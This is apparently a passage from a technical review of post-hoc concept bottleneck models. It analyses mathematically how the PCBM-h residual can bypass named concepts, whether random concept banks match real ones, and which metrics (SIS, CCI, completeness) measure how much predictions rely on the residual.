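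On these two tasks, a model without a residual now comes closer to the probe's accuracy than any published PCBM-h figure in the table. This result isn't limited to small images. Gong and colleagues tested PCBM-ReD with a larger CLIP backbone on 11 datasets, and it averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for the probe. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, it scored 84.48%, higher than the probe's 83.90%.

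Many recent comparisons leave out PCBM-h. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan et al., 2026) lists the plain PCBM at 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 52.0% on CIFAR-100, which are the original BRODEN figures. Newer models reach 89.8% and 72.1%, but most of that gap disappears if the PCBM is replaced with the hybrid, which reaches 87.4% and 69.1%. The same table lists CBM-Suite at 92.5% on CIFAR-100, but that model uses a stronger backbone. Gong and colleagues' plain linear probe already reaches 87.5% on CIFAR-100 with the larger CLIP backbone, so comparing raw accuracies across different backbones reveals little about the bottleneck itself.

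Some newer comparisons also account for how many concepts a model uses. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models, including a plain PCBM, that use around 30 concepts per class on average. The hybrid doesn't fit naturally into such a comparison because its residual adds a weight for every dimension of the embedding.

A residual may still have an advantage on specialised images. PCBM-ReD's accuracy on HAM10000 was 81.4%, nearly two points below the probe, and Gong and colleagues suggest that general-purpose language models may struggle to describe skin tumours in the right terms. A residual predictor can use features that no person or model has named.

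## Does recovered accuracy show that the concepts are doing the work?

Recovered accuracy alone doesn't show that the hybrid's predictions depend on the concepts. With a linear residual predictor, the hybrid is a linear probe split into two parts, so with enough training it would match an ordinary probe even if every concept direction were random. The plain PCBM's accuracy is better evidence, but random directions can give good accuracy there too. A separate test is needed to check whether a "stripes" score measures stripes.

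### One linear classifier in two pieces

Let *z* be an image's embedding, written as a column. The concept scores are linear in *z*, so a matrix *A* with one row per concept gives them all at once as *Az*. If *W* and *b* are the concept weights and intercepts, and *R* and *b*ᵣ are the residual predictor's, the hybrid's logits are

*W*(*Az*) + *b* + *Rz* + *b*ᵣ = (*WA* + *R*)*z* + (*b* + *b*ᵣ).

The hybrid is a single linear classifier on the embedding, with weights *M* = *WA* + *R*. A linear probe has the same form, so a probe can represent any classifier that the hybrid can. The hybrid can also match any probe, whatever *W* and *A* are, because setting *R* = *M*\* − *WA* and adjusting the intercepts in the same way reproduces a probe with weights *M*\*. Fitting *R* therefore searches the same set of classifiers as fitting a probe, and if both fits use the same loss and the same images, the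 lowest loss they can reach is the same.

For example, suppose the embedding has two numbers and the best probe for "malignant" gives them weights of 2 and 1. A sensible concept might point along the first number with a concept weight of 1.5, contributing (1.5, 0). The residual learns (0.5, 1), and the total is (2, 1). If a meaningless concept that points along the second number with a weight of −3 replaces it, that concept contributes (0, −3) and the residual learns (2, 4). The total is again (2, 1), so the two hybrids make identical predictions with different concept weights.

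The result needs several conditions:

- **The concept scores and the readable classifier must both be linear.** Yuksekgonul and colleagues also allow a decision tree as the readable classifier, and Rocchi and colleagues pass the scores through a sigmoid. A linear residual can't exactly cancel either of these.
- **The residual must be linear and read the whole embedding.** If it sees only part of the embedding, it can copy only some probes.
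- **The probe must use the same loss and data.** For the birds and HAM10000, the hybrid is equivalent to a new probe on the downloaded network's embedding, which may be more or less accurate than that network's own last layer.
- **A best *R* must exist.** If a linear classifier can separate the training images perfectly, larger weights always reduce the cross-entropy loss further, so there is no best finite *R*.

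The last condition can fail in practice. The tests where tables appeared with dogs used five classes and either 50 or 100 training images per class (the paper gives both figures). With at most 500 images and an embedding of at least 512 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate the classes perfectly. The final weights then depend on the penalty and on when training stops.

The loss is convex, so when a best *R* exists, training cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. The hybrid and the probe then assign the same probabilities to every training image, but they can differ on new images whose embeddings vary in directions that the training images did not cover.

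### The penalty pulls towards the concept model

The published hybrids have a penalty on the squared size of *R*. Since *R* = *M* − *WA*, the fit can also be written in terms of the combined weights:

minimise over *M*:  E[ *L*(*Mz* + *b*, *y*) ] + μ‖*M* − *WA*‖²,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty and *b* now stands for the combined intercepts. A probe with an ordinary L2 penalty has μ‖*M*‖² as its last term, which pulls its weights towards zero. The hybrid's penalty pulls them towards *WA*, the concept model's own weights on the embedding. If the penalty is very strong, the result is the PCBM with at most a change of intercepts. If it is very weak, the result is the probe.

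Between these extremes, some weights move further toward the probe's values than others. Suppose that, for one weight, the loss and the penalty are parabolas with curvatures *h* and λ. The hybrid's weight then ends up a fraction *h*/(*h* + λ) of the way from the concept model's value to the probe's. With λ = 0.01, a weight with *h* = 0.09 moves 90% of the way, while one with *h* = 0.001 moves only 9%. Curvature is higher in directions where the embeddings vary a lot, so the residual overrides the concept model most in those directions.

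The penalty of 0.01 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues report is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the embeddings. If a backbone outputs the same embeddings multiplied by ten, every curvature rises a hundredfold. The weight that moved 9% of the way to the probe now moves 91%, although the images, concepts and penalty are unchanged. The same penalty may therefore keep one hybrid close to its concept model but have almost no effect with another backbone.

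Early stopping has a similar effect. If *R* starts near zero, *M* starts near *WA* and moves towards the probe during training. With plain gradient descent and step size η, the fraction of the distance left after *t* steps is (1 − η*h*)ᵗ. After 300 steps, a weight with η*h* = 0.01 has about 5% of the distance left, while one with η*h* = 0.0001 has 97% left. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the steps, so these figures don't apply directly to their models. But training for ten passes through the data still affects how much the concepts matter, as the penalty does.

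Their CIFAR-100 hybrids probably ended up fairly close to the probe, because switching to a richer concept bank barely changed their accuracy.

### A nonlinear residual

The equation for PCBM-h allows any residual predictor, including a small neural network. With a neural network, the sum is no longer a linear probe and can be more accurate than one, but the concepts still needn't contribute anything. A ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Two ReLUs can reproduce any linear function, because *t* = max(*t*, 0) − max(−*t*, 0). A network with two spare units per class can therefore cancel the concept logits exactly and use its remaining units as an ordinary black-box classifier.

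Training is less predictable because the loss is no longer convex, so starting from the concept model may affect where training ends, even without a penalty. A penalty on the network's weights still favours the concept model, since a network with all its weights at zero adds nothing that depends on the image. But the penalty no longer measures the distance between two weight matrices, so the formulas above don't apply.

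### Accurate bottlenecks with random concepts

In a plain PCBM, every prediction has to pass through the concept scores. It might seem to follow that an accurate PCBM must have good concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that this isn't so for large banks. They considered a bank of *k* random directions and asked how well a linear function of the *k* scores can imitate a linear function of the embedding with weights *w*. On average over random banks, the squared error of the best imitation is at most

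λ_max (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖²

when *k* is less than *d*, and zero otherwise. Here λ_max is the variance of the embeddings along their most variable direction. The factor 1 − *k*/*d* appears because *k* random directions capture, on average, a fraction *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*. For a bank of 170 random directions in CLIP's 1,024-number embedding, the bound is only 17% lower than with no concepts at all. For a bank of 822, it is 80% lower.

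Real embeddings may need far fewer random directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that if all the embeddings lie in a flat subspace with *m* dimensions, where *m* may be much smaller than *d*, then *m* random scores are almost always enough to reconstruct the whole embedding.

For example, suppose every embedding has the form (*p*, *q*, *p* + *q*). Its dot products with two arbitrary directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), are 2*p* + *q* and −*p*. Although these scores are meaningless, a classifier that needs the embedding's third number can recover it by giving both scores a weight of 1, since they add up to *p* + *q*. Other weighted sums give the first two numbers.

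Schmalwasser and colleagues also discuss embeddings that lie on a curved surface. For these, the number of random directions needed to roughly preserve distances between points grows linearly with *m* but only logarithmically with *d*. But undoing a projection from a curved surface may take a nonlinear classifier, which a standard PCBM doesn't have. The flat case is therefore more relevant here, to the extent that real embeddings are close to flat.

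They tested the idea on four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone, the CUB bird dataset with a ResNet-18, and Elements, a synthetic set of simple shapes with known colours and textures. They filled the concept matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled each row to length 1, froze the matrix, and trained only the final linear classifier, with an elastic net penalty as in a PCBM. Midavaine and colleagues had used a similar test in their replication.

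On all four datasets, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Banks of real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random banks of the same size. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the embeddings from the scores on the random directions. Its error fell as they added directions, which fits the reconstruction argument.

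Real concepts have a much clearer advantage when each class can use only a few of them. Srivastava and colleagues compared models with an average of five nonzero concept weights per class. Their model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from labels that an object detector assigns to the training images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Backbone and task | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
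|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CUB | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

Random concepts do much worse than VLG-CBM's with the CLIP backbone, but they beat Label-free CBM by 15 points with the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 had probably already been trained to recognise bird species, in which case even a random direction would carry a lot of information about the species. So limiting the number of concepts makes accuracy a better test, but not a reliable one on every backbone.

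Showing only a model's largest concept weights is not equivalent to training it with a limit on the number of concepts. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest concept weights for each class. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. VLG-CBM had been trained with five concepts per class, and only 0.12% of its predictions changed.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the underlying weakness the "linearity problem" and argue that it lets recent models bypass the bottleneck entirely. To prevent this, Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear layer between the concept scores and the classifier, so that accuracy depends on whether the concepts are relevant. This would not be enough for a hybrid, because a linear residual could still predict from the embedding directly, even though it could no longer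 cancel the concept part exactly.

The random-bank results support the conclusion that high accuracy is possible without any meaningful concepts, but they don't prove that real concept banks are meaningless. Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves, which is called leakage. A veil score, for example, could carry extra information about the lesion and still measure veils well. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the evidence that leakage makes a model less interpretable is often inconclusive, and that trying to eliminate leakage leads to impractical models.

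### Do the scores measure the named concepts?

Schmalwasser and colleagues call concept scores faithful if they predict the true concepts as well as possible on the task's own images. Elements is useful for testing this because each image contains one object whose true shape, colour and texture are known. The model has to choose among 36 classes.

They learned the concepts from several sources and trained a classifier on the concept scores, as usual. They also applied the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes directly to the scores, which works only if the scores represent the intended concepts.

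| Source of the concepts | Concepts correct on task images | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
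| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the faithful scores in the top row from the Grounding DINO scores in the bottom row, where the correct rule barely beats random guessing (about 3%).

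Concept accuracy can also mislead. Scores learned from images in which every object had the concept were right only 70% of the time, yet the correct rule worked almost perfectly on them. The directions were probably good, and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong. For Grounding DINO, accuracy can instead overstate how well it detects concepts. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a scorer can reach high accuracy while missing many of those that are present.

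Schmalwasser and colleagues identify a shift between the images that define the concepts and the images in the task as one of two causes of unfaithful scores. This shift is the main risk for a PCBM with BRODEN concepts. The concept directions learned from visually different images were 98% accurate on those images but only 77% accurate on the task.

They estimate the shift from how well a classifier can tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. The estimate needs no concept labels for the task. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB with BRODEN. It is more useful for ranking concept datasets than as a guarantee, because their upper limit on the concept error is at least 100%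 when the classifier separates the sets perfectly.

The other cause is systematic error in concept labels from vision-language models. Random mistakes largely cancel out during training, which is why the scores in the table held up with a quarter of the labels wrong, but mistakes that follow a pattern in the images don't cancel. If a model labels every picture of water as containing a boat, the "boat" direction will partly become a water direction. Labels with errors still lead to the right direction if the errors are uncorrelated with every number in the embedding.

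Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure both the size of the label errors and their correlation with the embedding. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO on this measure. But with the correct rule, Grounding DINO's scores were by far the worst and DINOv3's were the best. The models behind these scores were also trained in different ways, so the choice of labeller may not explain the whole difference. Even so, such small differences in correlation seem a poor basis for choosing a labeller.

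Systematic label errors affect the original PCBM less directly, because it uses CLIP's text vectors as concept directions without labelling any images. The problem may also be smaller for photographs than the Elements results suggest. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its poor performance on Elements to the unfamiliar geometric shapes on white backgrounds.

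### Are the important concepts in the picture?

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a plain PCBM on real photographs. They reproduced Yuksekgonul and colleagues' bird model with the same backbone and 112 concepts. For each test image, they multiplied each concept's score by its weight for the predicted species, ranked the concepts by the product, and checked whether the top-ranked concepts were among the image's concept labels.

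The top-ranked concept was present in 49.3% of all test images and in 55.4% of the correctly classified ones. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top-ranked concept was "white throat". When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top one was present 84.3% of the time, so many of the absent concepts must rank first because of their weights.

The existence test is somewhat harsh, because the absence of a concept can be good evidence. If a species never has a white belly, a negative weight multiplied by a negative "white belly" score correctly raises that species' logit. The test counts this as a failure, but it still shows that a list of top concepts may not describe the bird in the image.

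Aysel and colleagues also tested whether the scores come from the right part of the image. Applying a concept vector to the backbone's features at each location, before the backbone averages them, produces a heat map for the concept. They matched 89 of the concepts to 12 body parts and checked whether the centre of the right part fell in the hottest area. For each image's top concept, this happened 13.3% of the time when the area covered a twelfth of the image, and 59.0% of the time when it covered half. A randomly placed area would contain the centre about 8% and 50% of the time, so the heat maps did only slightly better than chance. Midavaine and colleagues likewise found that such maps highlight the whole object instead of the specific part.

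One explanation is that concepts tend to occur together. In an example from Aysel and colleagues, hooved animals tend to have four legs and stand on grass, so a "hooves" direction can pick up these features and give a high score even when no hooves are visible. That may be good enough for classification, but it makes "hooves" a misleading explanation.

The third test, which compares concept weights with human annotations, is less convincing. For each concept, it measures the similarity between the concept's weights for all 200 species and the annotated values for those species, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Black eye" scored −0.63. But adding the same number to a concept's weight for every species can change this similarity a lot without changing the predicted probabilities. The score for a concept that most birds share, such as black eyes, may therefore reveal very little about how the model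 classifies birds.

Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is. Their findings apply equally to the concept part of a PCBM-h. A hybrid built from this bird model could match the probe's accuracy and still list "white throat" as the main concept for a black-throated bird.

### What to compare the hybrid with

A hybrid's accuracy is still useful for checking the fit. If it matches the probe's accuracy, the residual has made up for any accuracy lost by using the concepts. If it falls far short, as on ESC-50, the cause is more likely to be the fitting or the baseline than the concepts.

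The developer can test the concepts by replacing the bank with a random one of the same size and refitting both parts. If the real and random PCBMs are equally accurate at the same sparsity, the named directions have added nothing to accuracy. A difference in accuracy between the two hybrids would mean that the penalty or early stopping had left the concept part with some influence. The developer learns little if the hybrids are equally accurate, because both may have reached the probe's accuracy.

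Even if the named directions clearly outperformed random ones, that would show only that they are useful for prediction. In the Elements tests, concepts from visually different images allowed perfect classification even though they did not represent what they were supposed to. Koh and colleagues treat high concept accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a trained network through its concepts. Measuring concept accuracy requires concept labels on images from the task. For the lesion classifier, a dermatologist would have to mark the blue-whitish veils in a sample of HAM10000 images so that the developer could compare those labels with the veil scores.

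## How much of each prediction flows through the residual?

The residual's share of a prediction depends on how the hybrid is divided into a concept part and a residual part, which can be done in more than one way. It also depends on the measure, because a residual can supply most of the evidence for a prediction without changing the predicted class. For PCBM-h, the published accuracies imply that the residual changes at least 16% of predictions on CIFAR-100 and at least 9.4% on CIFAR-10, but the true figures could be much higher.

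### Effective concept weights

Part of the residual predictor may do nothing more than raise or lower the weight on named concepts. A developer can isolate that part with the pseudoinverse of *A*, written *A*⁺, which stands in for an inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. Multiplying an embedding by *A*⁺*A* keeps whatever some combination of the concept directions can produce and removes the rest. The hybrid's logits are then

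(*W* + *RA*⁺)*Az* + *R*(*I* − *A*⁺*A*)*z* + *b* + *b*ᵣ,

where *I* is the identity matrix. This is the same model with the same predictions. The first bracket holds the effective concept weights, which are the displayed weights plus the part of the residual that lies along the concept directions. The second term is a remainder at right angles to all of those directions.

In the two-number embedding from earlier, the best probe for "malignant" has weights of 2 and 1. In the first hybrid, the sensible concept has a displayed weight of 1.5 and the residual is (0.5, 1), so the concept's effective weight is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. In the second hybrid, the meaningless concept has a displayed weight of −3 and the residual is (2, 4), so the concept's effective weight is −3 + 4 = 1, and a reader who relies on the displayed weight gets even the sign wrong.

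An effective weight is the change in the logit when an embedding moves so that one concept score rises by 1 while the other scores and the remainder stay the same. The displayed weight doesn't measure this total change, because the same movement also changes the residual's output.

If no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, the displayed weights *W* cancel out of the effective weights. Substituting *R* = *M* − *WA* gives *W* + *RA*⁺ = *MA*⁺, which depends only on the combined weights *M* and the concept directions. A hybrid trained until it matches the probe therefore ends up with the same effective weights whatever concept weights it started from. The displayed weights affect the effective weights only to the extent that the penalty or early stopping keeps the hybrid from matching the probe.

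This gives a precise form to Yuksekgonul and colleagues' concession that adding the residual may change a concept's net effect. They also warn that concept weights may not reflect causal effects, since estimating those requires care about how concepts interact. Effective weights have the same problem because they describe how the classifier responds to the embedding, not what would happen if someone removed the dog from the photograph.

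Effective weights are also harder to interpret. The sparsity penalty leaves each class with nonzero weights on only a few concepts, but *RA*⁺ usually adds a nonzero amount to every concept's weight, so a CIFAR-100 hybrid with the BRODEN bank has up to 17,000 nonzero effective weights.

Similar concepts make this worse. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "animal" are (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), which both have length 1 and point in nearly the same direction. A residual of (0, 1) then becomes a weight of about +3.57 on "animal" and −3.43 on "dog". These large weights mostly cancel, and neither is very informative by itself. If two concepts have exactly the same vector, the data can't determine how to share weight between them, and the pseudoinverse splits the addition equally.

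The concept bank determines how much of the residual can be moved into the concept weights. If the residual's weights were equally likely to point in any direction, the share of their squared length that could be moved would on average equal the share of the embedding's dimensions that the bank spans. That share is at most 17% for BRODEN and 80% for the largest CLIP-text bank. If the bank spans the whole embedding space, the entire residual can be moved, and the hybrid is a PCBM with dense weights.

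### A remainder at right angles can still carry the concept

The remainder can still be correlated with the named concepts, even though its weights are perpendicular to theirs. Correlation depends on the images as well as the weights, and the image embeddings may tend to be high on both of two perpendicular directions or low on both.

The earlier example of embeddings with the form (*p*, *q*, *p* + *q*) shows this. If the concept score is *p* and the residual has weights (0, 0, 1), the residual outputs *p* + *q*. Its weights are perpendicular to the concept direction (1, 0, 0), so it adds nothing to the effective concept weight, but its output contains the whole concept score. If *p* and *q* are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the concept score and the residual's output is about 0.71.

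The effective weight in this example isn't unique. Residual weights of (1, 1, 0) also output *p* + *q* on every possible image, but they add 1 to the effective concept weight. An L2 penalty would favour the smallest weights that give the same output, (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which add ⅓. Real embeddings probably don't lie on an exactly flat surface, but where they come close, effective weights depend partly on the penalty.

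A developer who cares about correlation can instead run an ordinary regression of the residual's output on the concept scores. In the example, the regression gives the concept a weight of 1 and explains half of the variation in the residual. The remainder is uncorrelated with the concept score. The weight describes how the residual's output tends to differ in images with higher scores, so it includes the effects of unnamed features that accompany the concept. For example, if veils tend to occur on large lesions, a residual that detects size will add to the weight of "veil".

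Some joint hybrids deal with this correlation explicitly. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that learns how its residual and its concepts vary together. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) treat concept information in the residual as unwanted leakage and propose three ways to reduce it.

Reducing the overlap is a different goal from reducing reliance on the residual. Debot and Marra point out that a residual with no concept information can still determine every prediction using other information. Even heavy overlap does no harm if the classifier ignores the residual.

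### Shares of a single prediction

For one image, the most direct measure is the margin, the difference between the logits of the two highest-scoring classes. The hybrid adds the outputs of its two parts, so the margin is the sum of a contribution from each. The table, which omits intercepts, shows three cases for a lesion that the hybrid classifies as malignant rather than benign.

| Case | From concepts | From residual | Margin | Residual's share |
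|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour "malignant" | +0.4 | +1.2 | 1.6 | 75% |
| Concepts favour "benign" | −0.4 | +1.2 | 0.8 | 150% |
| Residual favours "benign" | +1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −50% |

In the first case, the concepts alone would have given the same answer, but with a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.83. In the second, the residual reverses the concepts' answer, and its "share" exceeds 100%. Dividing by the sum of the absolute contributions avoids such percentages, but it gives 75% in the first two cases and so does not show that the residual reversed the second decision. Reporting the two contributions with their signs is better.

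With more than two classes, the margin between the top two can fail to show that the residual changed the predicted class. Suppose the concept logits for classes A, B and C are 1.0, 0.6 and 1.5, and the residual adds 1.2, 0 and −2.0. The hybrid's top two classes are A and B, and their margin consists of +0.4 from the concepts and +1.2 from the residual, as in the first case. But the concepts alone would have predicted C. A developer should therefore also compare the hybrid's predicted class with the class that has the highest concept logit.

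The residual's share also depends on whether it is calculated from displayed or effective weights. If 0.9 of the residual's 1.2 lies along concept directions, the concepts' contribution is 1.3 of the 1.6 under effective weights, and the residual's share falls from 75% to 19%. The lower figure is fair for measuring how far named directions can account for the prediction. It would be misleading next to a chart of displayed weights, because the extra 0.9 doesn't come from those weights.

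In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) track a related quantity in language models trained with concepts from the start. Their concept layer also adds its contributions, so they can divide each logit exactly between concepts and the residual. As they increased training compute over three orders of magnitude, the concepts' share of the prediction grew and the residual's shrank. The same trend may not hold for PCBM-h, because its backbone wasn't trained on any objective involving concepts. Any measure of the concept share also reaches 100% if the residual is deleted, even if accuracy collapses, so it needs to be reported with accuracy.

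### Counting changed predictions

The simplest measure for a whole dataset is agreement, the share of images for which the PCBM and the PCBM-h predict the same class. It requires no new training, since removing the residual from a hybrid leaves the original PCBM. But agreement measures only whether the predicted class changes, so a residual that raises the probability of the predicted class from 0.51 to 0.99 counts as having no effect.

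Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is similar, but it removes only the part of the residual that varies between images. If *y*ₓ is the model's normal prediction for image *x*, and *ȳ*ₓ is its prediction when the residual no longer depends on *x*, then

SIS = E[ 1(*y*ₓ = *ȳ*ₓ) ],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. A score of 100% means that the residual's image-specific information never changes the predicted class.

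Strictly, the second prediction averages over the residuals of all the training images. Debot and Marra found that this required too much computation for models whose residual is an embedding, so they substituted a single average residual, or a learned value when they trained with a penalty on the residual. For a PCBM-h with a linear residual predictor, the average output is easy to compute because it equals the output for the average embedding.

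Replacing the residual with its average can give a different result from dropping it. Suppose the residual adds 1.0 to the malignant logit on average and 1.2 for one lesion, whose concepts contribute −0.4. The hybrid's logit is 0.8, so it predicts "malignant". Dropping the residual gives −0.4, which changes the prediction to "benign", while using the average residual gives 0.6, which leaves it unchanged. This lesion therefore counts as changed under agreement with the PCBM but unchanged under SIS, which keeps the residual's average contribution of 1.0.

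Averaging the residual is better for finding out whether it supplies information about individual images. Dropping it shows how far the hybrid has moved from the PCBM the developer has already inspected, including any general shift towards one class.

Like the margin, SIS depends on how the developer divides the model. The developer averages the whole residual when using displayed weights, but only the remainder when using effective weights. If SIS is low with displayed weights and high with effective weights, the residual is mostly changing the weights of named concepts. If SIS is low with both, the predictions depend on directions that the bank doesn't cover.

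SIS can look high when one class is much more common than the others. The ISIC test set has 400 benign lesions and 100 malignant ones. If the concept part predicted benign for every lesion and the residual reduced the number of benign predictions to 400, SIS would be 80%, even though the concepts do nothing to separate the two classes. Debot and Marra used modified versions of accuracy and SIS on one of their datasets because it was imbalanced. For an ordinary two-class task, it helps to compare SIS with the agreement a constant prediction would achieve.

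A high SIS also does not show whether the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. Debot and Marra assume that they do, and convert each concept to yes or no to keep extra information out. A PCBM uses continuous scores that can carry much more information than the named concept, so a PCBM-h could have a high SIS and still rely on a misleading "stripes" score.

They distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model is functionally interpretable if a person can follow how it combines its inputs, and they put PCBM-h in this group because it adds a readable score to one other number. Representation interpretability requires the inputs themselves to have human meanings. A hybrid that takes its whole answer from the residual would be interpretable only in the functional sense.

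Their example of the statistical uncertainty in SIS contains an error. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over *n* independent images is likely to be from the true value:

P( |estimate − SIS| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

For an estimate of 60% from 1,000 images, the reported 95% interval of 58% to 62% is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the correct interval is about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of 2 points would need about 4,600 images. Even the normal approximation, which is less cautious, gives a margin of about 3 points for 1,000 images. The CIFAR test sets have 10,000 images, for which Hoeffding's margin is 1.4 points.

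### Measuring information and loss

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), propose a completeness score that compares amounts of information:

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*).

The numerator is how much the concepts *c* reduce uncertainty about the label *y*, and the denominator is how much the concepts and the input *x* together reduce it. The score is 1 if the input adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide, and 0 if the concepts alone provide none.

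To estimate what share of a model's predictive information is available from its named concepts alone, Havasi and colleagues train a model with named concepts and a side-channel of unnamed ones. They then train a small network to guess the side-channel's values from the named concepts, and compare the model's predictions using the guessed values with its predictions using the real ones. The score is the reduction in uncertainty with guessed values divided by the reduction with real ones. With two equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so if the average loss is 0.4 bits with guessed values and 0.2 bits with real ones, the score is (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75.

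They tested it on bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score for patients who may be getting worse. As they gave the models more groups of concepts, the models' score rose to 1. On the bird photographs, it reached 1 before accuracy with the true concept labels peaked. Their explanation is that a label can contain something the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly.

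Debot and Marra give a convincing counterexample to Havasi and colleagues' suggestion that the completeness score also shows how much a model relies on its side-channel. In their example, a linear model gives every concept a weight of zero and bases its answer on one unnamed unit. If that unit's value can be worked out from the concepts, the completeness score is 1, even though the concept weights explain nothing. Unlike SIS, which measures whether the prediction changes without the residual, the score measures whether the concepts could have predicted the answer.

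PCBM-h is especially exposed to this problem because its residual and concept scores come from the same embedding. If the concept directions span the whole embedding space, a network can compute the residual's output exactly from the scores, and the completeness score is 1 however large the residual is. A large enough bank of random directions would give the same result. Binary concept labels from human annotators would make the test stricter, but most PCBM datasets don't have them.

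Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure contributions to predictive performance instead. Let *v*(*S*) be the reduction in loss when the classifier has access only to the parts in *S*. With two parts, concepts *c* and side-channel *r*, the concepts' contribution is

φ_c = ½ *v*(*c*) + ½ [*v*(*c*, *r*) − *v*(*r*)].

The concepts' contribution, φ_c, is the average of the predictive power they have alone and what they add when the side-channel is already available. The side-channel's contribution, φ_r, is calculated the same way, with the roles swapped. Concept channel importance (CCI) is φ_c / (φ_c + φ_r). The calculation comes from SAGE, a general method for dividing a model's predictive power among its inputs.

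Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 0.6, the side-channel alone by 0.7, and both together by 0.8. The concepts' contribution is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.35, the side-channel's is 0.45, and CCI is about 44%. Both parts provide much of the same information, and the formula splits the credit for it equally. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show which part the classifier used.

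CCI can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the concepts contribute 0.5 and the side-channel contributes −0.1 because it makes predictions worse, CCI is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. Kalampalikis and colleagues saw no such cases in their experiments. They recommend keeping CCI above 0.5, the point at which the two contributions are equal, but this doesn't guarantee that a person can rely on the concept explanation for a given image.

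One of their own results shows how much CCI can overstate the concepts' contribution. They classified clothing photographs using eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", which can't distinguish a T-shirt from a shirt or a sandal from a sneaker. Even a classifier given the true concepts reached only 60% accuracy. Their model with a side-channel reached 92.4%, with a CCI of 0.80. By this measure, the side-channel contributes only a fifth of the total, but without it, roughly a third of the predictions would have to change.

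They also measured permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when one part's values are shuffled between images. On the same clothing task, shuffling the side-channel lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points and shuffling the concepts lowered it by 59. Across their datasets, the side-channel had to be limited more strongly for the concepts to become the more important part under permutation importance than under CCI. For PCBM-h, a shuffled residual would come from a different image and could push a prediction towards that image's class, so this test is harsher than averaging.

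Another of their analyses could transfer easily to PCBM-h. They measured how much the side-channel's output for each class varied between images. It varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't identify, and was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which they can. The same calculation on a hybrid's residual logits would show which classes depend most on the residual, unlike a single average for the dataset.

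### How often does the residual change the answer in PCBM-h?

In an appendix, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare PCBM and PCBM-h predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the 170 BRODEN concepts. They group images by the PCBM's confidence and plot how often the two models agree. The models usually agree when the PCBM is confident, and most changes in prediction occur when its confidence is low and its prediction is probably wrong. They also report that the residual changes confidence less on images where the PCBM is confident.

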